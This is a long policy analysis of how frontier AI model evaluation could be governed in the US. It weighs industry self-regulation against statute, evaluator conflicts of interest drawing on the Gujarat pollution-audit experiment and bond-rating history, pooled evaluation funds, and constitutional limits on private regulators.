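Anthropic's finances could make holding back even harder. The company was preparing a share offering in the autumn. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that it had committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of which reportedly cannot be cancelled. A company with such large fixed costs loses money quickly if it delays a product.

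However, Stan reports that Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down, although no law required its rivals to do the same. If OpenAI keeps that promise for long while others race ahead, the payoff table is too pessimistic.

Many people inside the companies nevertheless want the government involved. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. One reason may be that rivals risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on a slowdown among themselves.

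Even a favourable account of self-regulation leaves a role for compulsion. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) recommends peer inspections for AI companies, modelled on those that American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its author sits on the nuclear inspection body's advisory board, yet argues that an AI equivalent would fail unless all the big companies took part. The article also says that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear harsher government rules, and doubts that the US government can still make that threat credible.

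### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Tests can help estimate a model's risks, but they can't determine whether those risks are acceptable. Suppose evaluators agree that a model would speed up drug research and has a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out a mass killing. Whether to release it depends on how much weight to give each outcome, and many of the people at risk will never be the developer's customers. The accountability argument is that legislatures, courts and the public should have a say in that choice.

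Altman told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and for people's freedom to use it. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) objects to leaving that trade-off to people in his position. Altman may be right that some risk is worth taking, since society accepts deaths from cars and medicines. But elected legislatures set the framework for those risks, and voters can replace the legislators.

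Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, has made this case at the Brookings Institution. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* addresses how to ensure that AI developers make decisions in the public interest. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Governing the AI Transition* that without rules, companies can act unilaterally in their own interest. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, he objects to the White House accord on the same grounds, because it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

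Unlike a voluntary body, a court can compel a company to hand over internal documents. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, uses Meta as an example. She writes that the company began to set up its own oversight schemes around 2018, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. The case concerns social media, not model evaluation, but it shows how a company can run a visible oversight scheme while withholding the most important evidence.

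In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". That is too broad a verdict on self-regulation in general, since supporters credit nuclear peer inspection with safety improvements. Lawsuits usually come after the harm. The Common Dreams article on Anthropic's share offering argues that the law has to require testing and licensing beforehand because no payment can make up for a catastrophe.

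Public accountability could also change what evaluators look for. A developer has its own reasons to test whether its model could help someone build biological weapons, because a disaster could destroy the company. It has less reason to test whether hiring software that a customer built on its model rejects qualified applicants, who bear the loss and may never learn why they were rejected.

Kalkar and colleagues also use the example of a model that may need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. They want lawmakers to decide which uses need checking, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm is and whether people can contest the decision. Evaluators would apply those criteria but not choose the risks themselves.

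A statute does not automatically broaden the tests in this way, since the FRONTIER Act's assessments cover only catastrophic risk. Who helps write the rules also matters. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society, creators, users and others affected by AI to be represented.

The main objection is that legislators don't understand the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building AI. Representative Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never legislate on medicine, energy or airplanes (Common Dreams, *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*).

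Lieu has the better argument about who should set the limits. Congress can decide how much risk is tolerable without knowing how to run a cyberattack test, just as it can regulate medicines without designing clinical trials. Johnson's point is stronger on technical detail. Wheeler himself warns that lawmakers tend to define the future in terms of what they already know, which makes it risky to legislate while a technology is changing fast.

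### What the polls show

Polls suggest that most Americans favour compulsory standards, but provide less evidence about who the public wants to enforce them. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted mandatory independent safety standards for developers even if these slowed AI development.

They also cite a 2025 survey by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private verifiers (IVOs). In it, 56% of respondents trusted independent experts to develop the guardrails, 67% had a positive impression of IVOs and 70% thought they were an important first step. Fathom has an interest in the result, and most respondents probably knew of IVOs only from the survey's description.

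The polls support compulsion and independence more clearly than they support any one institution. A public agency, a licensed private evaluator or a supervised SRO could each provide the independent experts that respondents favour. Many people also have no firm view on the politics. In an Ipsos poll cited by a City Journal article that favours self-regulation, most Democrats and most Republicans did not know which party had the better plan for AI.

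### Powers that nobody uses

A regulator may have a power and not use it. In June OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate frontier models before release, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines how that would work. The evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could launch its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry out the evaluations.

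Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and one team takes 30 days to evaluate each model. A single team could finish about 12 of the 20 evaluations that year. The other eight models would reach the market without a completed test, even though every developer had obeyed the law.

Regulators may also lack the will to act. Khan argues that product liability, consumer protection and criminal law already apply to AI companies, and urges officials to enforce them in response to the Hugging Face attack. But she also describes a Congress distorted by money, courts that go easy on corporate lawbreaking and an executive that has stopped enforcing laws against the wealthy. A new AI statute would depend on the same institutions, so if she is right, it might also go unenforced.

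An agency might also hesitate to suspend a model that other parts of the government use every day. Just Security points out that the US government depends on Anthropic, a company it has openly clashed with.

The law may also arrive late. Wheeler counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress in February 2026 and about 1,200 in state legislatures, and few of them will pass. According to the Los Angeles Times, doctors identified black lung disease among coal miners in the mid-19th century, but federal rules on coal dust came only in 1969. An industry body could do useful work in the meantime, provided companies did not use it as a reason to prolong the delay.

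### The interventions of summer 2026

The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that officials acted over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then, later that summer, over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fear of cyberattacks drove both interventions, which Axios calls "improvised regulation".

Anthropic and the government never settled the facts about Fable in public. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Anthropic denied that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous. The company said that rival models could do the same and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence.

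If Anthropic was right, the suspension punished one company without making anyone much safer. But publishing the government's evidence might have taught attackers the technique if the government was right. The Examiner article takes no side and says the country has no neutral way to settle such a dispute.

Third Way sees the episode as an argument for mandatory vetting, because the existing approach is opaque and ad hoc. It could also be an argument against mandatory vetting, since a government that uses export controls arbitrarily could use a testing law the same way. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, which suggests he would want wide discretion.

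Much depends on the procedure a statute requires. A better process in June would have applied a published test to Fable and to comparable models from other companies. Anthropic, or at least an independent reviewer with security clearance, would have seen the evidence. The order would have had an expiry date and been subject to quick judicial review. The FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections. A statute that only let an official suspend any dangerous model would make June's improvised approach permanent.

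In *Send Them In*, Leicht is wary of giving the security agencies a large role, because it would move power far from democratic oversight. He wants the government to empower third-party evaluators and secure their access to developers. Outside evaluators could have checked whether rival models shared Fable's abilities, but someone in government would still have had to decide how to respond.

### The limits of national law

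An American statute could keep a model off the US market wherever its developer was based, but it could not stop a developer abroad from training the model or selling it elsewhere. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that no single jurisdiction can limit which AI capabilities exist, because researchers publish the knowledge and anyone can buy the computing power. It distinguishes rules on developing AI from rules on using it. A country can enforce a rule about AI use in its own hospitals much more easily than a worldwide limit on what models can do.

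This limit also makes a statute a weaker solution to the problem in the payoff table. If US law made A and B test fully, a foreign company C could still rush and take some of their customers. This is a bigger problem for a small country's law than for an American one, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all based in the United States. A federal law could bind most of the companies that compete at the frontier, though not their Chinese rivals.

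Voluntary schemes can operate across borders without a treaty. The Paris signatories include Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Sakana AI from Japan. But neither the United States nor China signed, and any company, foreign or American, is free to stay out.

### Entrenching the largest companies

Compulsory testing could protect the companies that already lead the market. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. If a review cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earned $20 billion and 20% at one that earned $100 million.

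Wheeler (2024) shares part of this concern even though he wants stronger regulation. In *Licensing AI is not the answer*, he calls AI licensing impractical and anti-competitive. He prefers technical and behavioural standards developed and enforced by a dedicated regulator. A company would have to meet the standards but would not need permission to enter the market.

Large companies can also influence a statute while Congress is writing it. The Los Angeles Times column argues that the AI industry welcomes regulation as long as the industry designs it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given lawmakers proposals. Critics make the same charge against an SRO, where the leading companies may help write the rules directly. Aidan Gomez of Cohere warned of a "cartel" when he attacked an industry body. A small developer can testify against a bill or challenge an agency's rule in court, but it may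 have no way to contest the rules of a private body it doesn't belong to.

Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting small companies, as Illinois and the FRONTIER Act do with their revenue thresholds. Hassabis's capability thresholds would help small companies less, because a start-up would face the full review as soon as its models could compete with the leaders' models.

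## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

A law can require a developer to undergo an evaluation and still let it choose the evaluator. Illinois will do this from 2028, and under the FRONTIER Act the largest companies would hire their own licensed verifiers. The objection is that an evaluator chosen and paid by the company it judges has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be, because it loses future work by reporting bad news. If a developer can hire either of two evaluators, and one has a record of finding serious problems shortly before a launch, the developer has a reason to hire the other.

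### When honest reporting pays

A simple condition shows when an evaluator gains from telling the truth. Let *p* be the chance that a back-check catches a false report, *F* the penalty for it, and *L* the fees that honesty would lose. Honest reporting pays when

*p* × *F* > *L*.

If the evaluator could also save money by skipping the tests and making up a result, that saving belongs in *L* too.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model would fail a safety test. The evaluator earns $2 million a year in profit from the developer and could keep the work for another five years. Its chance of keeping the contract is 90% if it files a clean report and 60% if it files a bad one, so reporting a failure would cost it $3 million on average (30% of $10 million). Running the test properly would cost another $1 million, which brings *L* to $4 million. If a back-check exposed a false report, the evaluator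 would lose its licence and $20 million in profits from all its clients. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $2 million, which is less than *L*, so a false report is more profitable.

| Invented example | *p* | *F* | *p* × *F* | *L* | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | $20m | $2m | $4m | No |
| A pool pays, but the developer still chooses | 10% | $20m | $2m | $4m | No |
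| More back-checks | 25% | $20m | $5m | $4m | Yes |
| A larger penalty | 10% | $50m | $5m | $4m | Yes |
| An outside body assigns the evaluator | 10% | $20m | $2m | $1m | Yes |
| An outside body assigns the evaluator, without back-checks | 0% | $20m | $0 | $1m | No |

In this example, who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. If a central pool pays but the developer still chooses, a lenient evaluator still gets more work. If an outside body assigns the evaluator instead, the evaluator no longer has $3 million that depends on renewal. But without back-checks, it could still take its fee and skip the test.

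A higher fee makes a licence more valuable, which raises *F*. If the developer controls renewal, it also makes the next contract more valuable, which raises *L*. A higher fee is therefore safer when the developer does not control renewal.

Reputation can also deter false reports if clients or the public punish an evaluator that turns out to be wrong. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a similar argument about bond-rating agencies. Critics say that charging the clients who receive the ratings distorts the agencies' incentives, insofar as loss of reputation and regulatory penalties don't deter them.

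### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of these ideas is a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory private audits in 1996 because inspections by the public regulator seemed to be failing. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. On paper, the scheme had safeguards. Auditors had to be technically qualified and recertified every two years, a factory could not keep the same auditor for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

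These safeguards did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use, so it barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

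The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new audit rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
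- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants still under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

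### Changes in reports and in pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful form of air pollution, but 59% of readings in the back-checks were above it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would look compliant without attracting attention.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
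| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

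The same audit firms reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In 2010, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading under the new rules. This also bears on an objection from psychology, that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial however hard they try. At least in Gujarat, most of the false reporting disappeared when the incentives changed.

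Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

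The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports changed plants' behavior mainly when a serious penalty was likely to follow.

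The reform also did not persuade more plants to take part, and better incentives for auditors cannot help at plants that no auditor visits. Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, although failing to file could lead to closure. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but others took the risk.

### Four changes in one package

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depended on the others. Higher pay without back-checks could have gone back to the plants as kickbacks. Back-checks without random assignment would have left auditors competing for work by being lenient. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements.

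The evidence on the accuracy bonus and the back-checks is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, which suggests that it made auditors more honest. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change at the start of 2010 could have contributed. Auditors under the old rules also became more accurate after a surprise back-check. Those checks did not affect their pay, so the auditors may have thought that more checks could follow.

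The legal form of the scheme stayed the same throughout. A court had ordered the audits, private firms carried them out, and a public regulator received the reports. The experiment is strong evidence that changing a scheme's design can transform its results without changing its legal form. But the new design relied on the regulator's authority, because a plant could not reject its assigned auditor. The experiment also did not test an industry levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

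The benefits probably exceeded the costs. The researchers estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Standard and Poor's changes who pays

Bond ratings provide evidence from a market with only a few evaluators. Investors use ratings to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. In July 1974 S&P began charging issuers too.

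Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this switch as a natural experiment, comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before the switch, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

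The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving about $51,000 a year at the time. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that issuers gained bargaining power when they started paying for ratings.

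*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a later study of the same period, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It argues that paying an agency gave issuers a closer relationship with it and should have led them to share more private information. Agencies became better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, compared with agencies that charged investors. More optimistic ratings from agencies that issuers paid also predicted higher profits, so higher ratings are not necessarily wrong.

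Both effects could be real, since an issuer that pays can press for a better rating and also tell the agency more. Better information alone does not easily explain why ratings rose only where the conflict was greatest, unless those issuers also had the most good news to share. But the ratings also predicted defaults better, which pressure alone does not explain. The 1974 switch is therefore good evidence that payment affects ratings, but weaker evidence that it makes them less accurate.

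For AI, the disagreement suggests that a developer may share more with an evaluator it has chosen and trusts. If an outside body assigns the evaluator instead, a law or contract has to secure the access that the business relationship might otherwise have provided.

Letting the users of an evaluation pay for it doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings can be biased towards the interests of the investors who pay for them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. An AI evaluator paid by a large business customer could face similar pressure if that customer had already built products on the model and wanted a reassuring report.

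### Few developers and few evaluators

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, whereas frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen leading American developers and a few organisations that can test their models in depth. These smaller numbers change every term in the condition for honest reporting.

*L* is likely to be larger for an AI evaluator than it was for S&P. S&P rated bonds for many issuers and could offend one without losing much income, but an AI evaluator with three clients could lose a third of its income after one honest report. Assigning evaluators at random would still help, but if only two can run a difficult biological test and one has a conflict of interest, the choice is no longer random. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so frequent changes would be wasteful. For complex work of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments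 of more than a year.

*F* may be smaller than the law suggests. If a country has three qualified evaluators, revoking one licence removes a third of its capacity. A regulator might hesitate to do that, and the evaluators would know it. Concentration has one advantage, which is that a well-known evaluator has more reputation to lose. But Duflo and colleagues doubt, based on recent American history, that this is enough to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

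*p* also depends on how many assessments an evaluator does. If every audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, a team that audits 15 plants a year has only a 4% chance of going the year without one. An AI evaluator that does three assessments a year has a 51% chance. Repeating a random part of every AI evaluation would therefore be better than repeating a few whole ones.

A back-check must also be able to detect a false report. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology. But a second team testing an AI model may get a different result because it is better at drawing out the model's abilities, or because the developer has updated the model. Evaluators would need to keep the exact model version, settings and records for each test. Otherwise, an evaluator caught with a false result could blame the difference on the method.

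The 80% fall in false reports in the Gujarat experiment would therefore be a poor prediction for AI. But AI evaluators can also lose work by being honest or save money by skipping tests, so the changes that weakened those incentives in Gujarat should also reduce false reports in AI. The S&P study covers a market that has few evaluators, as AI does, but far more clients, so a single client may be able to apply more pressure in AI.

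### A pooled fund for AI evaluation

Kalkar and colleagues make the most complete proposal for having AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. They want a law requiring companies to pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale based on how complex their models are and how often they change them. A fund administrator would collect the money and assign and pay licensed evaluators (IVOs). Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees.

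Evaluators would submit a plan for each job, and a committee would first exclude any that lacked the necessary expertise, staff or security. It would then choose from the rest by comparing their costs or by rotation. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications, but could not choose one itself.

Assigning evaluators by expertise suits AI better than a lottery, because an expert in cyberattacks may know little about pathogens. But the committee would need discretion to do this, which would give developers a reason to influence it. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit that influence with fixed terms and published rules. The fund administrator would also not see the findings, so it could not favour evaluators whose reports pleased the industry.

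Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The body that licenses evaluators would also review a mix of random, high-stakes and disputed cases. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new assignments and could lose its licence.

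In the condition for honesty, assignment reduces *L*, repeated tests raise *p*, and the loss of assignments raises *F*. The plan has no equivalent of Gujarat's accuracy bonus. It would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for favourable results or for finding more failures. Paying for each failure would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate. A bonus for matching a back-check would avoid that problem, but only where two competent teams should get nearly the same answer.

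Other industries already use parts of this model. American companies pay legally required fees for the PCAOB's oversight of their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the reviewer. Appointment by the regulator provides the main benefit of assignment without a pool.

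### Keeping standards and evaluation apart

Choosing the evaluator fairly would not help much if the developers had written an easy standard for it to apply. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore keep industry money out of standard-setting and spend it on shared testing equipment and software, possibly through MLCommons, an AI engineering body.

The proposed multi-year agreements for evaluators would reduce the threat of immediate dismissal, but the threat would return as renewal approached. Paying for shared equipment is also less likely to bias a particular result than paying for a report. Developers could still gain an advantage if their engineers built the testing software, since they would know its weaknesses and could train their models on similar tasks. Evaluators would need to be able to inspect the software and add their own secret tests.

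Writing standards would cost less than large-scale testing, but without industry money, someone else would have to pay for it. Congress has been slow to increase CAISI's budget, and philanthropists have their own agendas. Industry would still have influence even if it didn't fund the work, because the people writing the standards would need information that only developers have.

Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work further. Lawmakers would choose which risks to evaluate, standards bodies would write the methods, a different body would license the evaluators, and regulators and courts would decide how to act on the findings. Evaluators could not sell a company advice on fixing the problems they found, a restriction borrowed from American accounting law.

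Some evidence suggests that such separation improves judgement even within one organisation. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency in which an internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with business. But separation can require new institutions, and Kalkar and colleagues admit that many of the bodies in their plan do not exist yet. Because there are so few frontier developers, Congress might reasonably combine some of these bodies at first. It is most important to keep the people who assign evaluators separate from the companies being evaluated.

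Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest that no funding rule removes, such as owning shares in a developer or hoping to work there. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. A waiting period reduces the reward for leniency, but it would also make evaluators harder to recruit, because most experts in the field already work for the developers.

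### Public majorities on boards

An industry-funded body can also try to protect its independence by giving public representatives most of the seats on its board, as FINRA does. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members develop conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from public priorities, even though public members still officially hold the majority.

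Two such members could be enough to give the industry side a majority on FINRA's board. One might hope for a job in the industry, and the other might advise an investor with a stake in it. Neither would necessarily break a rule or even notice that their judgement had changed. An AI body would be especially exposed to this problem, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, invested in one or received research funding from one.

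Fixed terms, regular disclosure and a ban on industry work for some years afterwards would slow the drift. A larger public majority would also help. On a board with 15 public and 7 industry members, three public members could side with industry and the public side would still have a majority of 12 to 10. But 15 seats would be harder to fill with people who are both independent and well informed.

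A public majority on the board also does not affect evaluators directly. If the board lets each developer choose its own evaluator, evaluators are just as likely as before to lose business for reporting honestly. The majority helps only if it votes to require assigned evaluators, back-checks and penalties, and keeps those rules when the companies complain.

### Which remedies need a law

Developers could adopt many of these reforms by agreement. The table shows what a statute would add.

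| Remedy | What companies can do by agreement | What a law can add |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned evaluators | Accept an outside body's choice | Stop a company from rejecting the evaluator or leaving the scheme |
| Pooled payment | Set up a joint fund or trust | Make every covered company pay |
| Back-checks | Give a second evaluator access | Secure that access when the company objects |
| Penalties for false reports | Withdraw a private certificate or withhold part of a fee | Bar an evaluator from legally required work |
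| Standards without industry money | Leave the writing to an independent institution | Provide steady public funding |
| A public majority on the board | Write it into the body's rules | Prevent the companies from changing those rules |

Companies fund some oversight bodies voluntarily. Clothing brands that join the International Accord, a factory safety agreement, pay fees on a sliding scale. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund an initial six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the Accord's funding depends on companies choosing to join, and the board's on Meta choosing to add more money.

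If developers can leave a shared evaluation fund, its administrator can face the same conflict of interest as an evaluator paid directly by a developer. Suppose six developers each pay $10 million a year into a voluntary fund, and one threatens to withdraw after a harsh report. No single evaluator depends on that developer, but the administrator would lose a sixth of its budget, so it could assign the developer a gentler evaluator next time. Multi-year commitments would delay this problem, and compulsory payment would remove it.

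A supervised SRO could run such a pool as well as a public agency could, but either would need legal authority. The European Commission already has that authority, because it can choose and pay the experts who evaluate a general-purpose model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the threat of losing a licence would raise *F* and the government's power to order repeat assessments would raise *p*, but the developer would still hire the verifier. The government would write conflict-of-interest rules under the bill that might limit shopping for a lenient verifier, but Congress would probably have to amend the bill to make developers pay into a common fund.

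## Legal limits on private and public regulators

A compulsory evaluation fund needs someone with legal power to collect the money and assign evaluators. The US Constitution limits how much of that power Congress can give to a private body. It also limits how far Congress can protect a public agency from the president, as the Supreme Court made clear in June 2026. Until such a fund exists, antitrust law restricts what rival developers can agree among themselves.

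### The private nondelegation doctrine

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give governmental power to a private body without adequate public supervision. Two Supreme Court cases about coal show how this limit applies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the largest producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry, including companies that objected. Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum coal prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the commission controlled the boards.

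Courts still ask whether the private body is subordinate to a public agency, but they disagree about how much control the agency must have. The fullest recent arguments concern the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC supervised the Authority but had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if the FTC thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's views.

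The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan notes in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that this wording comes from the law governing the SEC and FINRA. *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking system have upheld it.

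The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree about enforcement. The Authority can issue subpoenas, conduct searches and impose fines without asking the FTC first, although the FTC can review a penalty afterwards. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit accepted this arrangement because the FTC can write rules that restrain how the Authority uses its powers. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held the enforcement provisions unconstitutional, reasoning that reviewing a penalty afterwards does not give the FTC control over the investigation that led to it.

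The Supreme Court had told both courts to reconsider their earlier rulings in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). That decision allowed a private company to help run a communications subsidy fund because the government agency kept the final say. The Fifth Circuit has put its new ruling on hold, so the Authority still operates in most of the court's territory. Three states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court on 2 June to hear their case (Thornton, 2026, *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go*). The Court does not appear to have acted on that request by 4 December.

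In 2024, FINRA lost part of a case over its attempt to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could put the firm out of business before any public official had looked at the case. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers in place. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025, which let the ruling stand without endorsing it.

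### What the doctrine means for three AI bodies

The doctrine does not apply to an AI standards body that is a voluntary club, like the planned Standards Authority, because the club has no governmental power. It could apply if Congress ordered every developer to obey whatever rules the club wrote. The largest developers, through their seats on the club's board, could then regulate smaller rivals such as Cohere, much as the coal producers did in *Carter Coal*. A related complaint failed in the horse-racing litigation because the trial court found no proof that the racing authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. Executives of AI companies would have such an interest, so an independent majority on the board would help legally as well as politically.

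An SRO that can bar a model from the market faces the greatest legal risk. Its supervising agency would need the power to reject and rewrite its rules. If other courts follow *Alpine*, the agency would probably also have to review a ban before it took effect. To avoid a dangerous delay, Congress could let the SRO recommend a ban and authorize a public official to order a temporary one immediately. The FRONTIER Act already works this way when a verifier refers an imminent risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

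Supporters of an SRO can also cite the Fifth Circuit's opinion, which, according to FBT Gibbons, distinguished FINRA from the racing Authority because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. An AI SRO with supervision as strong as FINRA's might therefore survive a legal challenge even in the Fifth Circuit, the court that has been hardest on private enforcement.

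A licensed verifier that only reports is much safer legally, because the government decides what to do with the report. But if a law banned any release without a favourable report, the verifier would hold a veto, and an agency would need the power to overrule it. Letting the verifier issue its own subpoenas for records could also cause legal trouble. It would be safer for the agency or a court to enforce any request the developer refused.

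### The Appointments Clause objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, thinks better supervision would not be enough. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional, so an AI regulator modeled on it would be too. He relies on the Appointments Clause, which controls who may hold federal executive power. Senior officers need presidential nomination and Senate confirmation, but Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. FINRA's officials examine firms and enforce federal law, but they are not appointed in any of these ways.

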